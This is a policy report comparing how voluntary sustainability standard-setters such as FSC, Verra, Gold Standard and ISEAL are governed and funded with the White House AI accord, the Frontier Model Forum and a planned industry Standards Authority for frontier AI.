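The accord, the planned Authority and the Frontier Model Forum involve overlapping groups of companies.

| Company | Forum member | Signed the accord | Planning the Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No |
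| xAI (SpaceX) | No | Yes | No |

The accord's main gain is bringing in xAI, which has stayed out of the Forum and got a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's July index. An outside auditor could make more difference at xAI than at Anthropic, which already invites outside reviewers. Nvidia is an unusual signatory because its main business is selling the chips that other developers use to train their models, and it would lose sales if safety rules slowed those developers down.

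Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, both attended the lunch. Because the accord is voluntary, the companies face no formal penalty for staying out, whereas a large American broker that declined to join FINRA could not operate.

### The five questions

| | FINRA | White House accord | Planned Standards Authority |
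|---|---|---|---|
| Who founded it? | The brokers' association and the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange, which merged in 2007 | Zuckerberg drafted it; Trump and six companies signed | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Who votes on the rules? | A board of 12 public and 10 industry governors; the SEC approves most changes | No known voting procedure; each company writes its own minimum standards | Unknown |
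| Who pays? | Member firms | Presumably each company pays its own auditor | Unknown, probably industry |
| Who checks? | FINRA's examiners, with the SEC supervising FINRA | An internal team, a hired auditor and a board committee; nobody is known to supervise the auditors | Probably outside auditors that the Authority certifies; no government supervisor |
| What happens to a firm that breaks the rules? | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business | No stated penalty | Unknown |

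In the report's terms, the accord combines first-party standards with a check by an outsider the company hires. The Authority's standards would be second-party if its three founders controlled the board, and could come closer to third-party if outsiders held most of the seats, as they do at FINRA.

### The case for and against

Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start" that the whole industry could agree to, which is a fair defence of a short text written in about a week. The task force turned the accord's general promises into promises with dates within ten weeks, and legislation rarely moves that fast. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) includes interviews with several experts. One of them, Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the accord as a balance between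 regulation and the freedom to innovate, and pointed out that companies also need that freedom to make their models safer.

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting and auditing, not a regulator under White House control. A president who dislikes a company or wants faster progress could misuse such a regulator. But this argument requires independent standard-setters, and so far the planned Authority is independent only of the government.

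Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them. Gomez has a commercial interest because Cohere competes with these companies, but his worry is familiar in forestry. A testing programme that Google could easily afford might be a heavy burden for a small developer, just as an FSC audit was for a family with 20 hectares of trees.

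Other critics doubt that companies will police themselves at all. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the consequences of incidents like the recent hacks would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, thought only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. Bill Gates has also called self-regulation insufficient.

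Their concern is partly that voluntary promises will replace law. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI's growth and praised the companies for policing themselves. But the signatories accepted in the text that turning the four steps into law may eventually make sense. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also sought federal oversight before they planned a body without it, which counts against the idea that they designed the Authority to keep the government out. They may still have preferred a regulator they helped design and pay for to one Congress would have designed without them.

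## How standard-setters earn their money

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not said who would pay for their planned Standards Authority. The source of funding matters because a body that earns money from each certificate or credit loses income if a stricter rule reduces the number issued. FSC, Verra and Gold Standard earn most of their fees from certificates or credits, while PEFC relies mainly on membership fees.

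The table compares the bodies' main charges. It uses FSC's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025), PEFC's latest annual review, and the current prices in Verra (2026) and Gold Standard's *Fee Schedule* (2025).

| Body | Main charge | Who pays | How much it brings in |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSC | Annual fee based on hectares or sales | Certifiers, who pass it on to their clients | $69.9 million of a total income of $81.0 million (2024) |
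| PEFC | Membership fees | Mostly national certification bodies | 75% of a total income of about CHF 6.4 million (2025) |
| Verra | $0.23 per tonne claimed | Project developers | $23 million per 100 million tonnes |
| Gold Standard | $0.25 per credit, or $0.15 plus 2% of the credits | Project developers | $25 million per 100 million credits at the first rate |

### FSC's money comes from mills and traders

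FSC gets most of its income from an annual administration fee. It bills certifiers every quarter, and they recover the money from the forest owners, mills and traders they certify. In 2024 the fee brought in 86% of FSC's income. Another 10% came from ASI, a separate company, wholly owned by FSC, that supervises the certifiers. Donations came to only $49,000, and membership fees to less than $300,000.

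Forest owners contribute very little of FSC's administration fee income. FSC's *Annual Administration Fee (AAF)* (2024) set the rates for 2025. The fee for a certified forest was $10 plus a charge per hectare of 2 cents for plantations, 0.45 cents for temperate natural forest and 0.2 cents for tropical natural forest. There was no fee for small, lightly logged or community forests. The owner of a 100,000-hectare temperate natural forest therefore paid $460 a year. Even at the plantation rate, all 171.4 million certified hectares would have brought in only $3.4 million, about 5% of the fee income in 2024.

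Nearly all the rest comes from mills and traders, which pay according to their sales of forest products. In FSC's example, a manufacturer with sales of $6.2 million pays $1,637 a year, or about 0.03% of its sales. Traders pay less than a third of the manufacturers' rate, and the rate for both falls as sales rise. A manufacturer with sales of $2 billion pays about $42,000.

FSC therefore loses little money directly if a stricter logging rule drives away a forest owner, unless the mills then run short of certified wood and leave too. A stricter rule for mills and traders is a greater financial risk. More than half of the certificates held by mills and traders are in the Asia-Pacific region, where the number grew by 11% in 2025 (FSC, 2026). The region includes China and Vietnam, where FSC has had to investigate false claims.

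The fee also makes some penalties cheaper for FSC than others. A company still pays the fee while its certificate is suspended, but stops paying from the quarter after the certificate ends. Even so, expelling a manufacturer with sales of $2 billion would cost FSC only about 0.05% of its annual income.

### PEFC and its national members

PEFC's international office has roughly a tenth of FSC's income, but the two are not directly comparable because PEFC's national members run their own schemes. The office's other income comes from partnerships, participant fees, notification fees and smaller sources.

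PEFC's income does not seem to follow certified area closely. It rose from about CHF 5.9 million in 2024 to CHF 6.4 million in 2025, although the area shrank by 1.2 million hectares. One year is too short to be sure, and a national body that lost many certified forests might eventually struggle to pay its membership fee.

A national scheme has more leverage over PEFC than an individual mill has over FSC. PEFC's largest scheme, the North American SFI, accounts for 49% of its certified area. If SFI left over a rule it disliked, PEFC would lose that area and a fee-paying member.

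### What carbon developers pay

Developers pay Verra and Gold Standard fixed fees for reviewing a project and a further charge that depends on the number of credits. For large projects, the charge for credits is the bigger of the two. A new developer that registers a project with Gold Standard and receives 100,000 credits pays $6,500 for its account and the reviews, and $25,000 for the credits. The developer of the cookstove project, with 1,400 credits, would pay $350 for the credits and, before any discount for small projects, the same fixed fees.

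Gold Standard also lets developers pay 15 cents per credit and hand over 2% of the credits. If credits sell for $5, the 2% is worth 10 cents per credit issued, and both options cost 25 cents per credit. Above $5, Gold Standard earns more from the second option, so it gains from higher prices as well as from volume. This gives it a financial reason to protect its reputation, because buyers may pay more for credits they trust. Projects in the least developed countries pay 5 cents less per credit under either option.

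Verra charges for the tonnes a developer claims, minus the developer's contribution to the buffer pool, rather than for the tonnes Verra accepts. If a developer claims 100,000 tonnes after that deduction, the charge is $23,000. If Verra's review then cuts the number of credits to 50,000, the developer still pays $23,000, which is 46 cents per credit instead of 23. Verra does lose the charge if its reviewers reject the whole claim.

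This arrangement protects the review of a project but not the writing of the rules. A stricter methodology reduces the number of credits developers can claim, which lowers Verra's income. Developers watch these effects too. Gold Standard's list of questions about its new Paris-aligned rules includes one about how the changes affect credit volumes.

Some of Verra's newer charges depend less on credits. Developers using its new forest methodology pay $10,000 plus 25 cents per hectare, up to $150,000, for the deforestation data behind their baselines. A 100,000-hectare project pays $35,000 regardless of how much deforestation the data predict. Verra's current price list also no longer includes a royalty for people who write carbon methodologies, one of the incentives described earlier.

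In 2026 Verra also tested a charge for faster reviews. *Verra trials fast-track queue for carbon project reviews*, from ESG Post, reports that a project expecting fewer than 100,000 credits could join the priority queue for $10,000, with different fees for larger projects. Verra planned to spend the money on more reviewers.

### What a stricter rule would have cost Verra

The table uses the 18 forest projects that West and colleagues studied to show how much money could be at stake. It compares Verra's fees on the largest number of credits the developers expected by 2020 with its fees on the number the evidence supported, both at Verra's current charge and at 10 cents, the highest rate in an old version of its *Program Fee Schedule*.

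| | Credits | Income at $0.23 | Income at $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All expected credits | 89 million | $20.5 million | $8.9 million |
| Only the supported credits | 5.5 million | $1.3 million | $0.55 million |
| Difference | 83.5 million | $19.2 million | $8.35 million |

These figures show the size of the incentive, not what Verra actually earned. They rest on several assumptions:

- Developers claim every expected credit, and Verra issues them all.
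- The stricter rule applies before developers make their claims.
- All 18 projects still go ahead with 94% fewer credits to sell.
- Verra keeps its charge the same.
- The calculation leaves out fixed fees, contributions to the buffer pool, and the 2 cents Verra now charges each time someone transfers or retires a credit.

The third assumption favors the stricter rule, because many projects could not cover their costs with so few credits, and Verra might have lost much of the remaining $1.3 million as well. To earn $20.5 million from 5.5 million credits, Verra would have had to charge about $3.70 per credit, 16 times its current rate.

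At an illustrative price of $5 per credit, developers would have lost about $418 million in sales, nearly 22 times Verra's loss. Even a standard-setter with no financial stake in how many credits it issued would therefore have faced strong pressure from developers to keep the generous rule.

### Does the incentive explain what the bodies did?

Gold Standard charges for each credit under both its metered and simplified stove methodologies, but the metered one scored far better in Gill-Wiehl and colleagues' study. Charging per credit may have made Gold Standard more willing to accept weak measurement, but it cannot explain the difference between the two methodologies.

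Fees alone also do not explain FSC's record. FSC earns more as certified companies grow, yet it has expelled large companies, and FSC-certified forests in Central Africa had more large mammals than uncertified ones. Nor do fees explain its defeated motions. Motion 54, on firms that advertise a certificate without handling certified wood, put some of FSC's income at risk, because FSC charges firms on their sales of forest products whether or not the products are certified. But the economic chamber blocked the motion, and its members do not share FSC's income. They more likely opposed it because of the costs to their own businesses.

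The best evidence that fees influenced FSC is its worry that paying auditors differently would raise costs and drive firms away. A body that depended on certificate fees would have good reason to worry about this, but so would one that sincerely wanted to keep more forest under its rules, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive is at work.

Changes in Verra's fees do not settle the question either. Under the old schedule, which had a top rate of 10 cents per credit, Verra charged 1 cent for each credit beyond the first 10 million. Verra's *VCS Program Fee Schedule* then set fees of 5 cents each for the first 10,000 credits and 14 cents each for at least the next 30,000. A later version of Verra's *Program Fee Schedule* charged 20 cents for every credit, and the rate rose to 23 cents in 2025. Verra therefore came to earn much more from each extra credit a large project received, yet over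 the same period it replaced the forest rules that let developers choose their own comparison areas. Public criticism may have outweighed the financial incentive.

A higher charge can also help a strict body survive on fewer credits. Verra said it needed its latest increase to keep running high-quality programmes and reviewing projects on time. Gold Standard's *Update on Registry transaction fees* attributes its new charges on transferring and retiring credits to rising administration and infrastructure costs. Neither explanation shows whether the body was preparing for stricter rules or only for higher costs.

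A budget crisis after a strict decision would be stronger evidence, but FSC's accounts contain no clear example. FSC made small losses in 2016 and 2017, about $1.25 million in total. It expelled Schweighofer in February 2017, but one company's fee could not account for a loss of that size. FSC has made a surplus every year since, including 2021, when it expelled Korindo, and the following year.

FSC's reserves weaken the argument that it cannot afford to be strict. Its net assets grew from $14.3 million at the end of 2014 to $55.8 million at the end of 2024, or about nine months of spending. If a wood-tracking rule drove away companies that together paid a tenth of the administration fees, FSC would lose about $7 million a year and could cover the loss for almost eight years. But its reserves are now growing more slowly. FSC's costs rose by a third in 2024, and its surplus fell from $10.5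 million to $1.8 million.

FSC can also raise its fee each year in line with world inflation. *Annual Administration Fee (AAF)* (2025) announced a 5.7% increase from January 2026. Such increases would not make up for a large loss of customers, but they let FSC keep up with rising prices without needing new certificates.

Charging by volume gives standard-setters an incentive to be lenient, but there is little evidence that this determined how they behaved. FSC, Verra and Gold Standard all charge this way, so the practice also cannot explain why some of their rules worked better than others. Testing its effect would require a comparison with a body that did the same work for a flat fee.

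### The Frontier Model Forum's dependence on six members

The Frontier Model Forum does not sell certificates or credits, so it earns nothing extra when a company declares another model safe. Its six members seem to pay equal fees, so if one left, the Forum would lose about a sixth of its income. FSC would lose a similar share only if companies paying around $13 million a year left.

The risk that a member will leave can influence the Forum's staff even if no company threatens to do so. If the staff proposed that members publish every failed safety test and one company objected, the staff would know that insisting could lead the company to leave and several colleagues to lose their jobs. Members promise to support the Forum for at least three years, which offers some protection. If that period starts when a company joins, it ended for the four founders in July 2026 and will end for Amazon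 and Meta in May 2027.

The planned Standards Authority could have both problems. It would certify auditors, and if it charged them for each audit, it would earn more by making audits more frequent or easier to pass. There are few frontier developers, so it would also depend heavily on each one. With two years' spending in reserve, it could lose a large member and still have time to find other money.

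### Other ways to pay for AI oversight

Grants would reduce the dependence on AI companies, and philanthropists already share the cost of the Forum's $12 million AI Safety Fund. But a donor can lose interest or have strong views, and grants usually last only a few years, so they work better for a particular project than for permanent oversight. FSC, for example, received €200,000 from ISEAL's innovation fund for work on non-forest plant fibres, a tiny fraction of its fee income.

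A compulsory levy is more secure. In the United States, companies that issue securities must help fund the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body that writes accounting rules, so a company that dislikes a rule cannot punish the board by refusing to pay. The SEC reviews the board's budget each year and decides whether the fee is reasonable, as PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps FASB Accounting Fees Steady for 2026* explains.

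The income of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a public regulator, does not depend on how many firms it regulates. The FCA decides how much money it needs and divides the bill among those firms. For 2026/27 it needs £788.9 million, but £72.4 million in fines from the previous year will reduce the firms' bill to £716.5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA final regulated fees and levies for 2026/27* (2026). If a strict rule drove some firms out of business, the rest would pay more and the FCA's budget would stay the same. Imposing more fines would not increase its budget either, because the fines reduce firms' fees.

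A levy can charge different firms different amounts. The FCA's *PS26/14* groups firms by their business, and mortgage and consumer lenders, for example, pay a levy for debt advice. An AI levy could similarly charge the developers of the most powerful models for testing them, and exempt small companies that build on those models.

A levy needs a law to make it compulsory. Suppose a voluntary AI body needed $60 million a year and charged each of its six members $10 million. If one resigned, the other five would each have to pay $12 million, which would give them another reason to leave. A compulsory levy avoids this problem because a developer could escape it only by giving up the regulated business or moving beyond the law's reach.

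Lawmakers could also charge developers for the computing power they use to train models. Large developers would pay the most, and a company that trained only small models might owe nothing. But a fixed price per unit of computing would recreate the problem with carbon credits, because the body would earn more as companies trained bigger models and would lose money if it told them to slow down.

The solution is to set the budget first and use computing power only to divide it among companies. If the budget were $60 million and one company used half of all the computing covered by the levy, it would pay $30 million. If a safety rule then made every developer halve its training, the shares and the budget would stay the same. Companies would have a reason to under-report their computing, so someone would have to check the figures. FSC has a similar problem with sales and tells certifiers not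 to rely on a company's declaration alone.

Public money would end the dependence on AI companies. A small body could hire expensive specialists without asking the firms they test to pay. However, a government that wanted faster AI development could cut the budget after a decision it disliked, much as a company can threaten to leave the Forum. A budget fixed for several years or a levy set by law would make this harder, because the body would not have to ask politicians for money every year.

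## The ISEAL codes, and how each body measures against them

ISEAL is an association of organisations that set sustainability standards. FSC, the Marine Stewardship Council and the Rainforest Alliance were among its founders in the early 2000s. ISEAL writes rules for standard-setters, much as standard-setters write rules for companies, and other researchers already use its rules to assess them. Oxford Smith School's *Governing climate credibility* (2026), for example, drew on the rules to review the governance of climate standard-setters. It found that they were strongly committed to good governance but shared a need for long-term funding to support it.

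### From three codes to one

ISEAL's Credibility Principles (2021) set out ten core values of a credible scheme, including impartiality, transparency, truthfulness and measurable progress. Most are too general for a body to fail outright. The principles can also conflict. The principle of "value creation" favours low costs for participating companies, while independent audits and long consultations are expensive.

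ISEAL's codes turn these values into requirements. Until recently, separate codes covered writing standards, assurance (how a scheme checks compliance) and impacts (how it finds out whether it is achieving its aims). ISEAL merged the three into a single *Code of Good Practice for Sustainability Systems* (2023), which took effect in March 2024. Version 1.1, released in September 2025, clarified the wording without changing the requirements.

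The merger added a section on claims, which ISEAL had covered only in a guide. It also extended the code beyond standards with third-party checks. Under the new code, even a trade association can own a scheme, as long as it shares decision-making with the other people affected.

### What the code requires

The code has eight sections. These are the requirements that an outsider can most easily test:

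- **Decisions:** A balanced group of stakeholders, including people whom the scheme directly affects, decides what goes into a standard. It aims for consensus, and the voting rules must prevent any one group from controlling the result.
- **Consultation:** The body holds at least two rounds of public consultation on a new standard and at least one on a revision.
- **Responses:** After each round, it publishes the comments or accurate summaries of them, and explains how it considered each important issue.
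- **Complaints:** Anyone can complain about a certified company, an auditor or the body itself. The body sets time limits for assessing complaints and regularly publishes a summary of the cases it has closed.
- **Oversight of assessors:** Whoever supervises the auditors is independent of them and has the power to act against those that break the rules.
- **Results:** Every five years, the body publishes findings on whether the scheme achieves its aims and whether it does unintended harm. At least some of this work must try to separate the scheme's effects from other causes.
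- **Claims:** The body decides which claims companies may make, looks for misuse and can withdraw permission. The claims must be accurate.

Under ISEAL's guidance, 60 days is long enough for a first round of consultation and 30 days for a second, but the code sets no minimum. It also doesn't require standard-setters to make the changes that commenters ask for. In 2025, Gold Standard told participants that its core requirements were not open to revision. An NGO could still have objected to them, and Gold Standard could have met the code by publishing the objection and explaining why it made no change.

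A body can make urgent changes without consulting first, but it must publicly justify the urgency and include the change in its next consultation. ISEAL reserves this for cases where a standard is doing unintended harm. For example, a ban on one pesticide might lead farmers to use a more dangerous one that is not yet banned.

The code allows a company to choose and pay its own auditor. It requires someone other than the auditor who did the assessment to make the final decision, but that person can work for the same firm. In December 2024, when Gold Standard let auditors hired by developers make certification decisions, it said the new arrangement followed the ISEAL code.

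### Members and Code Compliant members

ISEAL has two main grades of membership. According to ISEAL's *Our membership*, ordinary members, called Community Members, follow a code of conduct and submit progress reports and improvement plans every year. They have three years to start monitoring their own results and do not have to show that they meet the whole Code of Good Practice.

Members that want the higher grade, Code Compliant, must pass an independent evaluation. ISEAL hires the evaluators, who review documents and decide whether the member complies. If they find a fault, the member must correct it by a deadline, and ISEAL publishes the improvements. In August 2026, ISEAL's website listed 46 members, 20 of them Code Compliant.

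FSC and Gold Standard are Code Compliant. PEFC and Verra are not ISEAL members. Bodies have to apply for membership, so this does not mean that ISEAL turned them down.

FSC and Gold Standard earned their status under the three old codes. ISEAL's *Forest Stewardship Council* gives October 2029 as the deadline for passing a full evaluation against the new code. ISEAL stopped evaluations for 18 months from March 2024 to give members time to adapt. A body could therefore keep its Code Compliant status for more than five years without completing a new evaluation. The old codes covered the control of claims only in guidance, so neither FSC nor Gold Standard has yet had to pass the new code's section on it.

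### How the six compare

The scores below are judgements based on the public record, not results of ISEAL evaluations. The code covers only schemes that set sustainability standards, check performance and allow claims about the results. The Frontier Model Forum and the AI developers have never promised to follow it, so a low score for them means that they are designed differently, not that they broke a promise.

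| Requirement | FSC | PEFC | Gold Standard | Verra | Frontier Model Forum | Developers' safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced decisions | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Not met: all six directors work for member companies | Not met: each company approves its own rules |
| Public consultation, with published responses | Met | Met | Met | Met | Partly met: it is taking comments on its jailbreak scale, but most of its guidance had no known public consultation | Not met: companies can change their frameworks without asking the public |
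| Complaints open to anyone | Met | Partly met | Met | Met | Not met: it has no public complaints procedure | Not met: outsiders have no known way to get an impartial decision |
| Checks on companies | Met | Met | Met | Met | Not met: it does not check whether members follow its guidance | Partly met: some companies invite outside reviewers, but most checks are internal |
| Oversight of assessors | Met | Met | Met | Met | Not applicable: it has no assessors | Not met: no outside body supervises the reviewers |
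| Monitoring of results | Met | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Not met: it does not publish evidence of whether its guidance makes models safer | Partly met: companies publish test results and risk reports, but mostly assess themselves |
| Control of claims | Met | Met | Met | Met | Not met: it has no public rules on how members may use their membership in claims about safety | Partly met: companies publish evidence for some claims, but approve the claims themselves |

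Some of the scores for the older bodies are debatable. Gold Standard gets "partly met" for decisions because its staff draft the rules and, according to the Carbon Credit Quality Initiative, it appoints the expert committee that oversees them. An ISEAL evaluator might score it higher, since Gold Standard passed under the old codes after making its technical advisory committee more balanced. Verra scores lower because its directors choose their own successors and its management can choose its advisers.

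PEFC's working groups seek consensus among different interests, but forest owners and companies dominate its General Assembly. PEFC loses a mark on complaints because it leaves most of them to its national members. The code lets a body delegate complaints, but the body must remain responsible for the whole system.

PEFC does well on the oversight of assessors. According to its agreement with IAF, 47 accreditation bodies supervise more than 164 certifiers. In its checklist, WWF marked PEFC down for not using an accreditation body that belongs to ISEAL. ISEAL's own code does not require this, though it does require accreditation bodies to meet an international standard and ISEAL's rules on oversight. The risk for PEFC is that two of the 47 bodies will judge the same mistake differently, and the agreement describes consistency between them as increasingly important.

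FSC and Gold Standard score "met" for monitoring results mainly because ISEAL's evaluators examined their monitoring and both made improvements. FSC, for instance, began a study of its social impact in Brazil. PEFC and Verra publish figures on certified area and credits, but neither seems to test its own effects regularly, as the code requires.

In the AI scores, "not applicable" is misleading if read on its own. The Forum gets it for supervising assessors because nobody assesses its members. A body that hired poor auditors and failed to supervise them would score worse on that line, even though its members would at least be audited.

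The score for claims is less obvious because the Forum does not issue a label. But ISEAL also counts statements about a company's association with a scheme as claims. If a developer tells a customer that it belongs to the Forum and so has a "track record of safety", that is a claim under ISEAL's definition. A standard-setter following the code would publish rules on such statements and give outsiders a way to report misuse.

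Some of these gaps would be easy to close. After the comment period on its jailbreak scale ends, the Forum could publish the comments and its reasons for accepting or rejecting them. It could also set up a complaints procedure without hiring auditors. Changing who sits on its board would be much harder, because the six companies would have to give up some control.

Developers would struggle more with consultation. A 60-day consultation on each of Anthropic's five policy versions of 2026 would have taken 300 days, far longer than Anthropic took to make all five. The rule on urgent changes would help only if the old policy was causing harm, so Anthropic would have had to combine some revisions or wait. Even without waiting, it could publish the comments it receives on each version and explain its response.

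### Questions for the planned Standards Authority

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI cannot be scored yet because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not published its rules. The ISEAL code suggests what to ask when they do:

- Who will approve the standards, and could the AI developers pass or block one without anyone else's agreement?
- Will outsiders see drafts in time to comment, and will the Authority explain how it dealt with their comments?
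- Can a researcher, a customer or a developer's own employee make a complaint, and who will decide it?
- Who will supervise the auditors that the Authority certifies, and how could an auditor lose its approval?
- How will the Authority find out whether its testing rules reduce harm, and will it publish bad results as well as good ones?
- What may a company say about a model that has passed, and who can make it stop?

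The question about auditors is harder for the Authority than for FSC because the Authority plans to both write the standards and approve the auditors. The code does not forbid this, but the Authority might hesitate to suspend an auditor if doing so drew attention to one of its own weak rules.

### How good is the yardstick?

The standard-setters that ISEAL judges also largely control it. Seven of ISEAL's 11 directors come from member organisations, including one each from FSC, ASI (which FSC owns) and Gold Standard. ISEAL's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) explains that members elect most of the directors, and that only Code Compliant bodies and approved accreditation bodies are legally members. An organisation that has passed the evaluation can therefore vote for directors, but an ordinary Community Member cannot.

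Members also settle disputes about evaluations. If an evaluator found that FSC took too long to deal with complaints and FSC disagreed, the case would go to the Membership Committee. This committee has up to seven people from member organisations, according to ISEAL's *Our Membership Committee*. It also hears appeals from bodies that lose their Code Compliant status. Its members understand how standards work, but they also know that an evaluator may one day make the same criticism of their own employers.

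Outsiders have more influence over the text of the code. Under the rules described in the 2023 annual report, they hold two thirds of the seats on the technical committee that approves the text. The board then checks only whether the committee followed the proper process. The committee had seven members in November 2025, according to Proforest (2025), a group that advises companies on responsible sourcing and had just joined the committee.

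ISEAL also depends less on its members' money than FSC does on fees from certified companies. In 2023, membership brought in £1.1 million of its £4.2 million income. ISEAL had 45 members at the end of that year, which works out to about £24,000 each. Expelling one would have cost it less than 1% of its income, unless that member paid far more than the others. Most of the remaining income came from grants, and the Swiss government was a major donor. By 2024, ISEAL's income had grown to £6.15 million, according to the Charity Commission for England and Wales.

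A more serious weakness is that the evaluations mostly test procedure. An evaluator who reviews documents can confirm that Gold Standard has a policy for surveying households, but not whether a family in Malawi still cooks over an open fire. ISEAL lists improvements to Gold Standard's assurance system. Audit reports must now name any outside technical experts and their affiliations, and auditors will give developers consistent deadlines for correcting mistakes. These changes are minor compared with the over-crediting that Gill-Wiehl and colleagues found in stove projects.

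FSC's Code Compliant status did not prevent the timber scandals that Earthsight exposed. In the last evaluation of its assurance system, FSC was told to clarify who reviews its risk plan, list its data sources more fully and organise its staff training better. These changes are sensible, but none would stop a mill from selling more certified wood than it had bought.

The new section on claims could make evaluations tougher. The code now requires claims to be consistent with data on a scheme's results, and the scheme's tracking of products to be "sufficient to prevent fraud". A strict evaluator could ask Gold Standard how it can still claim that a stove credit represents a tonne, or ask FSC how it would notice the mill's extra wood, while a lenient one might accept a written policy on claims. In the table, "met" for control of claims means only that a body can grant, police and withdraw permission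 to make claims. If the score also covered accuracy, the older stove and forest credits would count heavily against Gold Standard and Verra.

Code Compliant status is therefore weak evidence that a particular claim is true, but better evidence that a body consults the public, hears complaints and publishes information that critics can use. Gold Standard has the status and Verra does not, but they differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show whether the status leads to better results. Statistical studies that apply ISEAL's criteria to many schemes are a better test.

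*Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), a report by the American human rights non-profit MSI Integrity, reviewed 40 initiatives in which companies and other groups, such as NGOs, set standards together. It concluded that these initiatives could build trust and help participants learn, but were not effective at holding companies accountable, protecting people from abuse or getting victims a remedy. It argued that they should not replace public regulation. Because the review concerned human rights, it offers little evidence on whether a carbon credit is accurate or a certified forest has more wildlife. But it does give a reason not to treat seats for campaigners as proof that a scheme protects the people it affects.

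ISEAL has since worked with the UN human rights office on remedies for human rights abuses, and in February 2023 it published a tool for members to assess their own complaints systems. Its new code requires each body to handle complaints impartially and to decide what role, "if any", it will play in repairing harm that its audits uncover, so a body can comply even if it leaves those repairs entirely to others.

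## Which design features went with credible standards

FSC does well on ISEAL's requirements, but it combines campaigners among its founders, balanced votes, outside auditors and the power to expel companies, so its record alone cannot show which of these features matter. Research across many schemes can partly separate them, but most of it measures the schemes' written rules rather than what happened in forests or factories.

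### Ecolabels and their sponsors

An ecolabel is a seal that marks a product as better for the environment than its competitors. In *The institutional design of ecolabels*, Darnall, Ji and Potoski (2017) compared the rules of 189 ecolabels based mostly in rich countries. They sorted the labels by sponsor: industry associations, governments, and independent bodies such as NGOs. The labels' managers reported which rules each label had.

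| Rule | Industry (41 labels) | Independent (117) | Government (31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms must provide specific performance data | 93% | 79% | 90% |
| The label's owner assesses environmental or social impacts | 46% | 70% | 71% |
| Products must improve over time | 44% | 62% | 61% |
| Third-party audits | 49% | 64% | 68% |
| Third-party certification | 54% | 68% | 55% |
| Firms must report how they will correct faults | 68% | 80% | 65% |
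| Audits or assessments are public | 24% | 38% | 36% |

Industry labels called for performance data more often than independent labels did, but they less often required firms to improve or to accept outside audits. The differences on impacts, improvement, audits and certification were statistically significant, but those in the last two rows could be due to chance.

These are yes-or-no answers, so a label that requires a 1% improvement counts the same as one that requires 50%. The researchers also relied on what managers told them. Industry labels made up 30% of the eligible labels but only 22% of the sample, and Darnall and colleagues suspect that managers of the weakest ones were less willing to answer, which would make the true gap wider than the measured one.

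*Correlates of rigorous and credible transnational governance* (Van der Ven, 2015) scored 123 international labelling organisations, mainly from their public documents, on how many of 38 recommendations from ISEAL and other bodies they followed. Scores ranged from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The average was 0.54, and FSC scored highest at 0.97.

With other features held constant, the study estimated that private organisations scored lower than those connected to a state, and that organisations NGOs had started or mostly funded at the outset scored higher than others. If a state-run organisation had the average score of 0.54, an otherwise identical private organisation would score about 0.36, or about 0.52 if NGOs had founded it.

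Organisations that got most of their initial money from industry did not score significantly lower overall, but the estimate is imprecise. It is compatible with industry money cutting an average score to about 0.40 or raising it to about 0.59. However, these organisations did worse on involving experts in writing standards and on hiring competent auditors and checking firms thoroughly. The number of competing labels had no clear link with the score.

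FSC's first place is a little less impressive than it looks, because the index draws partly on guidelines from ISEAL, which FSC helped to found. The index also measures procedure rather than results. Carbon offset organisations averaged 0.66, one of the highest scores of any sector, yet most of the Verra and Gold Standard credits that researchers later tested did not represent real emissions reductions.

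Van der Ven's later book, *Beyond Greenwash* (2019), plays down the role of founders. It argues that a label's credibility depends on which businesses use it, and that labels aimed at large retailers tend to be more credible. Van der Ven reasons that such labels face more scrutiny, involve more groups in their decisions and earn enough to pay for good procedures. This fits one result of the 2015 study, in which the number of countries selling a label's products was the strongest predictor of its score. But the cause could also run the other way, since good procedures may make it easier for a label to win over large retailers and enter new countries.

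The people who make certified products rarely have much formal power over the rules. Bennett (2017), in *Who Governs Socially-Oriented Voluntary Sustainability Standards*, read the constitutions of 33 standard-setters. At most a quarter guaranteed votes or seats to producers, such as farmers, artisans and workers, and 18% gave them a veto. Bennett argues that including producers is desirable, but they are sometimes the people a strict rule would restrain. PEFC illustrates this difficulty because it gives forest owners an unusual amount of power.

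### Responsible Care

The chemical industry offers better evidence on results, because American factories must report their toxic emissions whether or not they belong to a voluntary scheme. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The gas leak at Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, caused much of the decline. In 1989 the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

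The programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies had to keep reducing waste, but each chose its own target, so a plan to use less office paper could in theory have been enough. Companies also graded their own progress. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, reported that the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

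King and Lenox weighted each factory's emissions by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each factory with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members.

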